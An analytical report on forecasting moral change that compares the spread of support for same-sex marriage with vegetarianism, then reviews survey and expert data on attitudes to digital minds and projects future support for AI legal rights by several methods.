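*Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) reaches a related conclusion about environmentally friendly behavior. In its model, the same campaign can set off a wave of change, do little or cause a backlash. Low costs make a wave more likely, but the outcome also depends on how much people care about fairness to others.

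### Knowing someone who is gay

In 1985, 23% of American adults told *Newsweek*'s pollsters that they had a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance. By 2008 the share was 67%. Rosenfeld attributes the rise to gay people coming out, partly because the AIDS crisis forced them to organize politically.

People with a gay friend were more likely to support same-sex marriage, even after Rosenfeld controlled for characteristics such as age, party and region. Having a gay friend added 0.74 to the log-odds of support, enough to raise a 35% chance of support to 53%.

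This estimate also limits how much of the change contact can explain. If 44% of adults gain a gay friend and each becomes 18 points more likely to support same-sex marriage, total support rises by about 8 points. Support in the General Social Survey rose by 27 points, from 12% in 1988 to 39% in 2008. Contact may also have worked indirectly, for instance if people with gay friends persuaded others, but these surveys can't show that.

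Even the 8 points may be an overestimate. Rosenfeld's data compare different people at one time, and gay people are more likely to come out to friends they expect to be supportive. He argues that if this were the whole explanation, the effect would have disappeared once he controlled for other predictors of support. But the effect could remain even then, because two people of the same age, party and region can differ in how tolerant they are, and a gay friend deciding whom to tell would notice the difference.

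Rosenfeld also found that the share of people with a gay friend passed 50% around 1995, about 17 years before support for same-sex marriage did. Forecasters couldn't have used this lag to predict when support would pass 50%, because nobody could calculate it until that had happened. The lag also wasn't stable, since support reached two-thirds in 2018, only ten years after the share with a gay friend did.

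After Massachusetts's highest court ruled for same-sex marriage in 2003, campaigners deliberately used contact to win votes, introducing legislators to married same-sex couples from their own districts. Some of the legislators had never talked to an openly gay person. Opponents failed to pass a constitutional amendment banning such marriages, although the governor and the Catholic Church were on their side. Public support for same-sex marriage was also rising, so it's unclear how many votes the meetings changed.

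Personal contact is probably unusually effective at improving attitudes toward gay people because others often get to know them before learning that they are gay. Farm animals can't benefit from this, since most people never get to know a pig or a chicken, and loving a dog doesn't stop many people from eating meat.

### Hidden opinions and thresholds

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran explains sudden change differently. He distinguishes what people privately want from what they say they want in public, and calls misrepresenting one's views preference falsification. People do it because supporting an unpopular side brings punishment, although hiding their real opinion also makes them uncomfortable. The more others speak out, the safer it becomes to join them. A government that almost everyone privately hates can therefore look secure until a small event sets off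 a rush to the other side.

His main example is the Iranian revolution. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. In December 1978, aides to Ayatollah Khomeini, the revolution's leader, were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already shown how much can depend on one person. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), he imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each.

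The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

Suppose someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1. The person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, a difference too small for an ordinary survey to detect.

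The general rule is:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Here r(t) is the share of people who have joined by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops when the share who have joined equals the share willing to join at that level.

The example may overstate how fragile collective behavior is. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) adds slight randomness to people's decisions, so someone near their threshold may join a little early or late. In one version of the model, a person with threshold 2 has a 45% chance of joining when only one person is rioting. The riot can then spread even if nobody has a threshold of 1, and small differences between crowds matter less. But randomness can also start a riot in a crowd with no instigator.

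### Tipping points in the laboratory

Two sets of experiments tested whether a minority can change what the rest of a group does. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups. In each round, randomly paired participants tried to give the same name to a picture of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who secretly worked for them and always used a different name.

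In the five groups where this committed minority was below 25%, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it was 25% or more, most of the other members switched. Minorities of 25% to 27% won over between 72% and 100% of them. In one case, a single extra person made the difference. But Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold is not universal.

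*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) studied 1,020 students in 54 groups. Participants repeatedly chose blue or green and paid a penalty if their partner chose the other color. The penalty was larger when more of the group was choosing the other color, so the first people to switch paid the most. At first everyone earned more from blue, but over time a growing number earned more from green, and everyone knew this was happening.

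The researchers calculated how many people had to switch before it paid the rest to follow:

tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × (b / p)

Here b is the benefit of choosing one's preferred color, and p is the maximum penalty for not matching. If the benefit is 40% of the penalty, the threshold is 30%. The model predicted that societies would almost always change if the threshold was below about 35% and almost never if it was well above that.

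| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from change | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants choose the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Baseline plus a poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Baseline plus public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |

(The researchers' later summary, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, gives ten successes instead of nine for the last two conditions together.)

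The model was right about 23 of the 24 societies in the first four conditions, but the researchers had set the benefits and penalties themselves or could observe them directly. A forecaster would have to estimate both for a whole country. They would also have to estimate what people know about each other's preferences, because with the same threshold of 43%, either no societies changed or most did, depending on that knowledge.

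The poll condition matters most for same-sex marriage. Pollsters had been publishing Americans' answers for years, so people could easily find out how many others agreed with them. If false beliefs about each other's views had been holding back a large majority, the polls should have helped correct those beliefs early on.

### Did support for same-sex marriage cascade?

Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, argued that upheavals will keep surprising people. Nobody can predict when one will come without knowing both how many people are hiding their views and how little it would take for them to speak out.

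Support for same-sex marriage did not rise like that after 2004. Burge gives the General Social Survey's figures:

| Year | Support | Average gain per year since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | 29.6% | |
| 2010 | 46.4% | 2.8 points |
| 2014 | 56.5% | 2.5 points |
| 2018 | about 67% | 2.5 points |

Someone in 2010 who extended the trend since 2004 in a straight line would have predicted 69% for 2018, only 2 points too high. These figures show little sign of a sudden break.

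Andreoni and colleagues use the red equal sign as an example of social tipping. In 2013, people changed more than 15 million social media profile pictures to the sign to show support for same-sex marriage. But national support in Gallup's polling rose only from 53% that year to 55% in 2014. The campaign may have made supporters more willing to show their views, but it didn't produce a jump in the polls.

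Thresholds can produce a steady rise. In Granovetter's first crowd, one person joins at each step, so the number of rioters grows in a straight line. But a forecaster could extrapolate a rise like that, so the theory would give no reason to expect a surprise.

Votes are a more direct test, because Kuran defines a private preference as the position someone would take in a secret ballot. If many Americans had been hiding their support for same-sex marriage, it should have done better in votes than in polls. Silver assumed the opposite, and after Maine's 2009 vote he wondered whether people were hiding their opposition. This isn't conclusive, since not all adults vote, but it doesn't support the idea of a hidden majority in favor.

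Preference falsification fits gay people themselves much better. Before the 1990s, most of them had strong reasons to hide their sexuality, and each person who came out may have made coming out easier for the next. Even so, the share of Americans with a gay friend took 23 years to rise from 23% to 67%.

It could also help explain the recent decline. Kuran expected people to exaggerate their support for the winning side after a revolution, which hides how many would turn against it. Some Republicans may have told pollsters that they supported same-sex marriage while that seemed the expected answer, and stopped when their party's leaders changed tone. There's no direct evidence for this, and some may really have changed their minds.

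None of this refutes Kuran, who noted that big social changes don't always come suddenly and limited his theory to revolutions that nobody anticipated. But forecasters can't use the theory to tell beforehand which kind of change is coming.

### Party leaders and courts

Attitudes toward gay people changed fastest in the early 1990s, when every generation began to grow more tolerant at the same time. Rosenfeld thinks Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign may have contributed. Until then, national leaders had ignored gay people or been hostile to them. Clinton promised to let them serve in the military, and in a televised speech he included them among the groups that politicians had wrongly treated as outsiders.

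The timing fits the idea that Clinton's campaign promises shifted opinion, but the General Social Survey has no reading between 1991 and 1993, so it can't show whether the shift came before or after the campaign. Clinton also went on to sign a law that required gay service members to hide their sexuality and another that denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages, but opinion kept becoming more tolerant. An explanation based on his promises has to account for why they influenced opinion when his laws did not.

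Barack Obama's endorsement of same-sex marriage in May 2012 had no visible effect on Gallup's national figure, which was 53% in both May 2011 and May 2013. It may have mattered for some groups. Burge found that support among people 65 and older had stalled at 35% to 40%, then jumped to about 50% between 2012 and 2014 for Catholics, mainline Protestants and people without a religion. This looks more like a response to public events than to the slow spread of friendships, although small samples can also produce such jumps.

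Researchers disagreed even about which way court rulings move opinion. In the pre-2013 work that Flores reviewed, some scholars doubted that rulings change opinion at all, others found that opinion follows the Supreme Court, and a third group thought that any publicity for gay rights provokes a negative reaction. After the 2015 ruling, support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls went from 60% to 61% in 2016 and 64% in 2017, about the same pace as before. This fits Tankard and Paluck's finding that the ruling didn't change people's own views.

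Party cues fit the decline among Republicans since 2022 better, although party leaders may be responding to their voters as well as leading them.

Vegetarianism never had a comparable ally in national politics, and politicians who have dealt with cultured meat have often tried to ban it. The lack of political support may have held vegetarianism back, but it could equally be a result of how few vegetarians there are, since politicians are unlikely to campaign against what nearly all their voters eat.

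### What could a forecaster have used in 1999?

A forecaster could have predicted which of the two changes would go further by comparing what each required of people. Giving up meat is harder than changing an answer in a poll, and a forecaster could have seen that without the Faunalytics survey, which was still 15 years away. The comparison would not have shown how far or how fast either change would go.

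Forecasters could also have used data on contact with gay people. *Newsweek* had asked about gay friends four times by 1997, and research published in 1993 had linked contact to more favorable attitudes. A forecaster could have expected support for same-sex marriage to grow, but a forecast based only on the direct effect of contact would have been much too low.

To forecast opinion from party and court cues, someone would first have had to forecast who would win elections and how judges would rule. Even someone who knew that a court would legalize same-sex marriage in 2015 would have found experts disagreeing about whether the ruling would raise public support, lower it or have no effect.

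Hidden opinion would have been the hardest explanation for a forecaster to use. Comparing anonymous answers with those given to an interviewer would have shown only whether people were hiding their opinions, not what their thresholds were. The theory is a reason to allow for a wider range of outcomes, but it doesn't support predicting a particular one.

All four explanations seem more convincing in hindsight than they would have at the time. Kuran argues that after a revolution, historians notice the signs that pointed toward it and overlook the others. By 2008, supporters of same-sex marriage had lost nearly three dozen state votes in a row, and only 39% of Americans agreed with them. In the early 1990s, the leading groups opposed to gay rights raised more than ten times as much money as those in favor, and in 2010 they still raised about three times as much. If support had stalled at 40%,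 the opponents' fundraising advantage and the lost votes would now look like the obvious reasons.

The same caution applies to explaining the difference by how much each change required of its supporters. That explanation is easy to favor once we know that vegetarianism didn't spread, and two cases can't show how much weight it deserves. A fair test would be to rate dozens of proposed moral changes by how much they require of supporters, and only then check which ones the public accepted.

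## What do surveys and experts say so far about attitudes to digital minds?

The first nationally representative American survey devoted to digital minds dates only from 2021, whereas forecasters of same-sex marriage could work from decades of polls. Many Americans already agree that a sentient AI would deserve some protection, but the share depends heavily on the question asked. Experts have also forecast how the public will react to digital minds, but most of their forecasts have no date on which anyone could score them.

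### The AIMS survey

The Sentience Institute, a research group that has also called for an AI rights movement, runs the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports its results from 3,500 American adults. The institute surveyed 1,232 of them in late 2021 and 1,169 in April and May 2023. Another 1,099 answered a supplement with mostly different questions between May and July 2023. Each sample roughly matched the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income, and has a margin of error of about 3 points.

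The questionnaire defines sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering, so a sentient AI would be a digital mind. Most of the moral questions ask how far people agree with a statement. The main surveys asked about sentient AIs, and the supplement repeated many of the statements without the word "sentient":

| Statement | Agree, any AI | Agree, sentient AI |
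| --- | --- | --- |
| Torturing them is wrong | 61% | 76% |
| They deserve respect | 56% | 71% |
| Damaging them without their consent is wrong | 46% | 65% |
| They belong in the moral circle | 36% | 45% |
| They should have legal rights | 27% | 38% |
| I would consider joining a protest against their mistreatment | 29% | 36% |

Different people answered the two versions a few weeks apart, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, but most of the gaps are too large to be chance. A forecaster who quotes "support for AI rights" without saying whether the question specified sentient AI could start from a figure that is off by 11 points.

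These percentages also make support look firmer than it is, because they count people who only "somewhat agree" and leave out those with no opinion. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports that in the 2021 wave, an average of 18% chose "no opinion" across the group of questions that includes legal rights. If the legal rights question was typical, the 37% who supported such rights that year were about 30% of everyone asked.

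Some people probably agree with whatever statement they are shown. In the 2023 supplement, 30% agreed that the welfare of AIs is one of the most important social issues in the world today. Far fewer would probably have named it unprompted. Pauketat and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and suggest that a long survey about sentient AI may lead people to assume that such AI is possible.

Comparisons within the survey are more trustworthy than the absolute levels it reports. In 2023, respondents extended less moral concern to sentient AIs than to animals or the environment. Among 11 kinds of AI, they showed the most concern for exact digital copies of human brains (3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5) and the least for video game characters (2.5). Language models, the kind of AI that most people now talk to, scored 2.9 under the name "complex language algorithms", below humanlike companion robots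 at 3.3.

People also distinguish between protection and rights. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Lima and colleagues, who asked more than 1,400 people about 11 possible rights for AI. Participants tended to reject most of them, including free speech and the right to sign contracts, but not protection from cruel treatment.

### Do people think AI is or could be conscious?

In 2024 the institute ran AIMS again with a nationally representative sample of 1,099 people, and gave the same survey to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares the two samples. The table also includes a survey by Ladak and Caviola, published in 2025, which asked whether AI could ever have "real feelings".

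| Question | Survey | Yes | No | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is any existing AI sentient? | AIMS 2023 | 19% | 42% | 39% |
| | AIMS 2024 | 17% | 45% | 38% |
| | AIMS 2024, Prolific sample | 11% | 64% | 25% |
| Could AI ever be sentient? | AIMS 2023 | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| | AIMS 2024 | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| | AIMS 2024, Prolific sample | 41% | 25% | 34% |
| Could AI ever have "real feelings"? | Ladak and Caviola | 25% | 44% | 31% |

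In AIMS, 24% or 25% of respondents think a machine with feelings is impossible, compared with 44% in Ladak and Caviola's survey. "Real feelings" may be a stricter standard than "sentient", a less familiar word, and the samples may also differ. The gap is far larger than any change AIMS has recorded over time.

The answer options also affect when the public seems to expect sentient AI. In the 2023 AIMS survey, respondents were asked how many years it would take for AI to become sentient, without a "not sure" option. Only 10% said it would never happen, and the median answer was five years, or 2028. But when Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 838 Americans for probabilities, the median estimate for AI with subjective experience didn't reach 50% until 2050.

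The same question can get different answers in different surveys. In 2023, 62% of respondents in the main survey supported a global ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 70% in the supplement, which asked more about AI's risks to humans. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the surrounding questions may explain the difference, much as Gallup's lead-in questions affected its results on same-sex marriage.

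In September 2025, the polling company Verasight surveyed 353 people who had used AI for mental health or emotional support. It asked them to choose among positions on AI rights instead of giving them a statement to agree with. *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* reports that 38% thought some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, 8% thought they should eventually have rights similar to humans', 34% opposed any legal rights and 20% weren't sure. These respondents may feel unusually warm toward AI, so the results can't extend the AIMS series.

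### Little change from 2021 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the first two waves of AIMS. If publicity and direct experience quickly changed moral opinion about AI, the change should have appeared in the 2023 results.

Attitudes toward digital minds have barely changed. Support for legal rights for sentient AIs went from 37.2% to 37.7%. Agreement that they belong in the moral circle fell from 48% to 45%, and agreement that they deserve respect fell from 75% to 71%. None of these changes was statistically significant. The share who think some existing AI is sentient didn't change significantly either, and the 2024 figure is about the same.

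Anthis and colleagues nevertheless report that moral concern "significantly increased". That is true of their questions about particular kinds of AI, where concern rose for ten of the 11, but not of the general statements about how people should treat sentient AIs. In the institute's earlier analysis of the same two waves, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) found significant changes on only nine of 93 measures and described public opinion as largely consistent with 2021. Of the 11 kinds of AI, they found a significant rise in concern only for animal-like companion robots.

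Fear of AI rose more clearly. The share of people who thought AI might harm them personally rose from 51% to 59%, and the share who thought it might harm future generations rose from 69% to 75%. Pauketat and colleagues speculate that growing fear may make people less willing to protect AIs. Two survey waves are too few to establish this, but the possibility is a good reason not to assume that more attention to AI will mean more sympathy for it.

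The newest of these national figures are two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the institute ran another wave and a supplement in 2025, but it gives no results from either.

### Age, politics and exposure to AI

Anthis and colleagues found significant differences by age, gender and how often people interact with AI. In the 2024 comparison, the Prolific participants were more liberal than the national sample, and Pauketat and colleagues estimated how much this and other differences between the samples contributed to the gap in answers. As a rough guide, their estimates imply that, other things equal, a very liberal person scores about 0.65 points higher than a very conservative one on a seven-point scale of concern for how people treat sentient AIs. Younger people also seem somewhat more concerned.

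A difference of 0.65 points is about a tenth of the scale, so in 2024 the treatment of sentient AI was far less partisan than same-sex marriage is now.

In the 2021 data, vegans expressed more moral concern, as did people who often read or watched material about AI. Owning an AI device made no significant difference. The Prolific participants had more experience with AI than the national sample but expressed less concern, and the traits the researchers measured explain only 4% of that gap. Much of the research on attitudes to digital minds relies on Prolific, so its results may understate national concern.

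### Concern was higher than the researchers predicted

Before the 2021 wave, members of the research team registered a predicted range for each result, expecting 80% of the ranges to be right. Both they and participants from an online forecasting platform underestimated moral concern for sentient AIs, but neither group underestimated how threatening people would find AI. The median forecaster predicted 24% support for a ban on developing sentient AI, while the survey found 58%.

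These are among the few resolved forecasts about attitudes to digital minds, but they tested whether people knew the current level of opinion, not whether they could predict a change. The percentages that the institute later published counted "somewhat agree" as agreement. Only two of the four researchers who made predictions did the same, so the other two were predicting a different quantity.

People can want a ban to protect AIs from suffering or to protect themselves from AIs, so the error on the ban doesn't show that forecasters underestimated sympathy for AI. In the 2021 data, caution about developing sentient AI was unrelated to moral concern for it.

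### What experts expect

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The median expert gave a 4.5% chance that someone would have created a digital mind by 2025, 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The estimates cover only digital minds that can be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human, so they might have been higher without that condition.

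For the questions about public reaction, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They then forecast the situation ten years after its creation:

| Forecast | Median | Width of the middle half of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens who believe that digital minds exist | 60% | 28 points |
| Citizens who favor basic protection from harm for them | 50% | 34 points |
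| Citizens who favor civil rights for them | 30% | 25 points |
| Chance that their rights are one of the five most contentious issues in US politics | 37.5% | 59 points |

The experts disagreed so much about the politics that the median on the last question means little. They agreed more that digital minds would speak up for themselves. The median probability that at least 10,000 digital minds would consistently claim to have good or bad experiences was 88%. The medians were 80% for demanding legal protection and 70% for demanding civil rights. Several participants noted that 10,000 is a low bar if there are billions of digital minds.

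Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. They recruited partly through digital minds research groups and AI safety organizations, and most participants had some connection to communities that already take the subject seriously, such as effective altruism. About a quarter of participants skipped the questions about public reaction.

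The specialists in digital minds gave the lowest median forecast of public belief (55%), and the philosophers and other academics gave the highest (66%), though the groups were so small that this difference could be due to chance. People who care about an issue tend to expect others to come around to their view, which could have inflated the forecasts, but these medians don't suggest that this tendency alone produced the 60%.

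Social scientists did no better than the public in the pandemic forecasting tournaments, so expertise is a weak reason to trust these numbers. Caviola and Saad put more weight on the reasons participants gave than on the numbers. No second edition of their survey seems to have appeared, so it's unclear whether expert opinion has changed since early 2025.

### Will AI rights divide people?

Lucius Caviola expects deep disagreement about digital minds, and he and Saad argue that it won't be resolved quickly. The public is already split on whether AI could ever be conscious. Expert agreement may not settle the matter. When Ladak and Caviola asked people to imagine that all relevant experts considered certain very humanlike AIs definitely conscious, most still doubted that these systems would have much subjective experience. People also disagree about rights, even when researchers tell them to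 assume digital minds exist.

The split could deepen because some people will form friendships or romances with AI systems and want to protect them, while others will depend on AI labor and lose money if these systems gain rights. One participant in the expert survey thought the political left might eventually take up the cause but would hesitate at first because it distrusts the technology industry.

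Writers have begun to argue about legal rights for AI. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, November 2026) argues that granting personhood to today's AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* (Naaman and Pasquale, 2026) describes concerns about AI consciousness as a proxy battle over moral and legal protection, and argues that no empirical test alone could settle the question. Anthropic has banned abusive behavior toward its models. These are the positions of a few writers and one company, so they are weak evidence of how divided the public is.

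The case that moral concern will widen steadily rests partly on history. Salt expected the law to keep extending protection to more animals, and it largely has. Several participants in Caviola and Saad's survey noted that protection from harm has often come before civil rights. Unlike animals, digital minds could also argue for themselves in human language, and greater wealth might make protecting them more affordable.

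AIMS offers some support for this view. People who are more concerned about animals and the environment also tend to be more concerned about sentient AIs, which might mean that concern spreads from one group to the next. But the correlation could also mean that some people are more compassionate in general, or more inclined to agree with survey statements. If concern were steadily widening, support for legal rights should have risen between 2021 and 2023, although two years is a short time for moral opinion to change.

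The two forecasts are compatible. If support for protection rose in every group but faster among liberals, concern would widen and people would also become more divided. The trend among conservatives and older people, who are the least sympathetic now, would distinguish the forecasts. Widening concern requires their support to rise too, while the forecast of division would be right if their support stayed the same or fell. A shrinking "not sure" group would also be informative, because its members could join one side or split between both, but the group hardly changed from 2023 to 2024.

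### Which of these forecasts can be scored?

Caviola and Saad's forecasts are hard to score because there is no agreed test for subjective experience. Their first date, 2025, has passed, and there is still no way to show whether a digital mind existed by then. The same problem will arise in 2030.

Polls can measure how many people believe in digital minds, but the forecasts about public opinion are for ten years after the first one appears, and people may never agree on when that was. The forecasts would come due in 2040 if the first digital mind appeared in 2030, and in 2050 if it appeared in 2040. If none has appeared by then, the forecasts don't apply.

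| Forecast | How to score it | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A digital mind by 2030, 2040 or a later date | No agreed test exists | On each date, if a test is found |
| Public belief and support for protection or rights | National polls | Ten years after the first digital mind, so by 2050 |
| Digital mind rights as a top-five US issue | Polls on the most divisive issues | Also by 2050 |
| At least 10,000 digital minds making claims or demands | Count the systems and show that they are digital minds | Also by 2050 |
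| The researchers' predictions for AIMS | The 2021 survey | Already scored: concern was higher than expected |
| The experts' guesses about their peers' median forecast of public belief | Caviola and Saad's survey | Already scored: 4 to 8 points too low on average |
| Division or steadily widening concern | AIMS results by age and ideology | No date given |

Of the forecasts in the expert survey, only the experts' guesses about one another have a clear result so far. All four groups underestimated how much public belief their peers would predict, though none of the errors was statistically significant. Guessing what colleagues think is a different skill from forecasting public opinion.

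A forecast of public opinion would be much easier to score if it named a survey question and a year. For example, forecasters could predict the share of Americans who will tell AIMS in 2030 that some existing AI is sentient. The 2025 AIMS wave could be an early test of forecasts based only on results through 2024.

Opinion on legal rights is harder to track, even if AIMS never changes its wording. For most people, a question about the rights of sentient AI is still hypothetical, so they can agree without giving anything up. If they come to believe that the AI doing their work is sentient, agreeing might mean having to give it up.

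## What would each method forecast for attitudes to digital minds?

In 2023, 38% of Americans with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs should have legal rights, according to the AIMS survey. The table shows each method's projection of that share ten years later. These projections only illustrate the methods. A real forecast should start from newer data, since the Sentience Institute ran the survey again in 2024 and 2025.

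| Method | Assumption | Support in 2033 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | Opinion stays where it was | 38% |
| Trend extrapolation | The change from 2021 to 2023 continues | 41%, with a range of 15% to 73% |
| Cohort replacement | 2% turnover and a 10-point age gap | 40% |
| Reference classes | Opinion moves as it did on immigrants' rights, abortion or homosexuality | 33%, 44% or 54% |
| Argument advantage | An advantage between −0.10 and +0.30 | 33% to 56% |

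### Extrapolating from two or three surveys

Support for legal rights went from 37.2% in late 2021 to 37.7% in spring 2023. Extending that rate in log-odds gives 41% for 2033. Each survey has a margin of error of about 3 points, and with both errors included, the projection could be anywhere from 15% to 73%. The range is this wide because the surveys were only about 17 months apart, so a ten-year projection multiplies any error in the 2023 figure by about eight.

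Extrapolating from other questions in the same two surveys gives absurd results. The shares agreeing that sentient AIs deserve respect and that they belong in the moral circle both fell, though neither decline was statistically significant. If those declines continued, the shares would be 37% and 26% respectively in 2033, and more Americans would want legal rights for sentient AIs than would think they deserve respect.

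Support for banning the development of sentient AI shows a clearer trend. Pauketat and colleagues report that it rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024. The total rise is almost twice the margin of error for a change between two such surveys. Extending the trend gives 86% by late 2034, with a range of 75% to 92%. The range is much narrower, partly because the first and last surveys are three years apart.

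This trend is hard to interpret as a change in moral concern, because people can want a ban to protect AIs or to protect themselves. If a ban worked, there would also be no digital minds for the public to have attitudes about. The experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed leaned the same way as the public, with only 8 of 65 thinking a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be bad.

### Replacement compared with the expert dates

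If 2% of the adult population is replaced each year, and support is 10 points higher among the people entering it than among those leaving, overall support rises by 0.2 points a year. The 10-point gap is an assumption, though younger people seem somewhat more concerned about AIs. Support would rise from 38% to 40% by 2033, a change too small for a survey of AIMS's size to detect.

Support would reach about 43% by 2050 and then stop rising unless new cohorts were even more supportive. If the oldest and youngest adults differ by 10 points, the youngest are only about 5 points above the average. Even a 30-point gap, as large as the one PRRI found on same-sex marriage in 2015, would add only 6 points in a decade.

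The median expert in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 20% chance of a digital mind by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. If the first one appears in 2030, replacement will have added little more than one point since 2023. The experts also expected rapid growth afterwards. Their median estimates suggest that within five years of the first digital mind, all digital minds together could have as much capacity to be benefited or harmed as a billion humans. Replacement would move opinion by about one point in those five years, so a quick public response would have to come from living people changing their views.

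### Borrowing a rate from another issue

A forecaster can also assume that opinion on AI rights will move as fast as opinion on some older issue. Strimling and colleagues estimated how much opinion on 33 moral issues changed worldwide per decade. Acceptance of homosexuality, for example, rose by 0.64 in log-odds per decade. At that rate, support of 38% would rise to 54% in ten years (from −0.49 to 0.15 in log-odds).

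The next table adds two American changes, calculated from Gallup's polls.

| Reference class | Change in log-odds per decade | AI rights in 2033 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same-sex marriage, United States, 2009–2022 | +1.00 | 63% |
| Homosexuality, worldwide | +0.64 | 54% |
| Same rights for animals as for people, United States, 2008–2015 | +0.49 | 50% |
| Abortion, worldwide | +0.24 | 44% |
| Equal rights for legal immigrants, worldwide | −0.24 | 33% |

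Of the 33 issues, acceptance of homosexuality changed the fastest. A forecaster who uses it as the precedent for AI rights is assuming that opinion on AI rights will change just as fast. The median change was only 0.20 in either direction, which would move support from 38% to 43% or 33%.

Same-sex marriage is still a tempting comparison, because support for it was 40% in 2009, close to support for AI rights in 2023. Most supporters also give up little by holding either opinion, at least while sentient AI is hypothetical.

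Contact is a weaker parallel. In the national AIMS sample from late 2024, 29% said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 64% of Prolific participants. The national share must have grown since then, but the Prolific participants expressed less moral concern than the national sample despite having more contact. Contact with gay people often changed attitudes because someone learned that a friend they already liked was gay. People usually know from the start that a chatbot is an AI, so they don't make a similar discovery.

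The debate over digital minds differs most from the debate over same-sex marriage on moral status. The main disagreement is whether an AI can have feelings, but opponents of same-sex marriage rarely doubted that gay people do.

Animals are a better match in what people would have to give up, because people benefit from using them. If support for AI rights grew as fast as support for equal animal rights did, it would reach 50%. But that rate is very uncertain because it comes from two polls taken seven years apart. Most supporters of equal animal rights also didn't apply that opinion to their own diets. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants expected people to act similarly toward digital minds, condemning mistreatment in surveys while continuing to use the systems. Others thought digital minds would do better than animals because they can argue for themselves.

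Abortion is the closest match on disputed moral status, but the direction of change to apply is unclear. Adding 0.24 treats support for AI rights as the counterpart of accepting abortion and gives 44%. But opponents of abortion are the ones who want to protect a being of disputed moral status, and they lost ground. Matching support for AI rights to their side reverses the sign and gives 33%. A forecaster has to decide whether AI rights resemble abortion because both are liberal causes or because both raise the question of who has moral status.

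Strimling and colleagues suspect that support for immigrants' rights fell because the number of immigrants grew. If so, support for AI rights could fall for the same reason. Digital minds could multiply far faster than any immigrant population and could compete with people for work. Fear of AI was already rising between 2021 and 2023. A larger population would also make granting civil rights more threatening, since digital minds with the vote could eventually outvote humans.

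Immigrants, however, are undeniably human, so the decline in support for their rights does not show how people settle a dispute over moral status. The rate is also uncertain. The −0.24 comes from all the available data, but in the preregistered analysis of 14 societies the fall was 0.16, and the margin of error included no change.

None of these classes is a good enough match to use alone. Averaging the three worldwide rates in the table gives +0.21 per decade, or a forecast of 43% in 2033. Averaging is a reasonable way to express uncertainty about which class to use, but the result depends on which classes a forecaster includes. Leaving out immigrants' rights would raise the forecast to 49%.

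### Measuring the arguments about AI rights

Nobody seems to have published an argument advantage for AI rights. The 33 issues that Strimling and colleagues studied include nothing about AI or animals. Measuring one wouldn't be difficult, since their survey needed only about 215 people per issue, who rated on a five-point scale how well each of seven arguments applied to each side.

Turning the result into a forecast would require a conversion rate based on the same measure of argument advantage. The American forecasts to 2030 used a yearly drift of 0.24 times the argument advantage, but participants in that study ticked arguments instead of rating them. If that rate still held, an advantage of 0.10 for AI rights would give 44% support in 2033, and 0.30 would give 56%. If opponents had an advantage of 0.10, support would fall to 33%.

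It isn't obvious which side would have the advantage, because both supporters and opponents of AI rights can appeal to harm, fairness or liberty. Supporters can say that mistreating a sentient AI is cruel and that owning one denies it freedom. Opponents can say that AIs with rights would be harder to control and might harm people, or that letting them compete with workers would be unfair.

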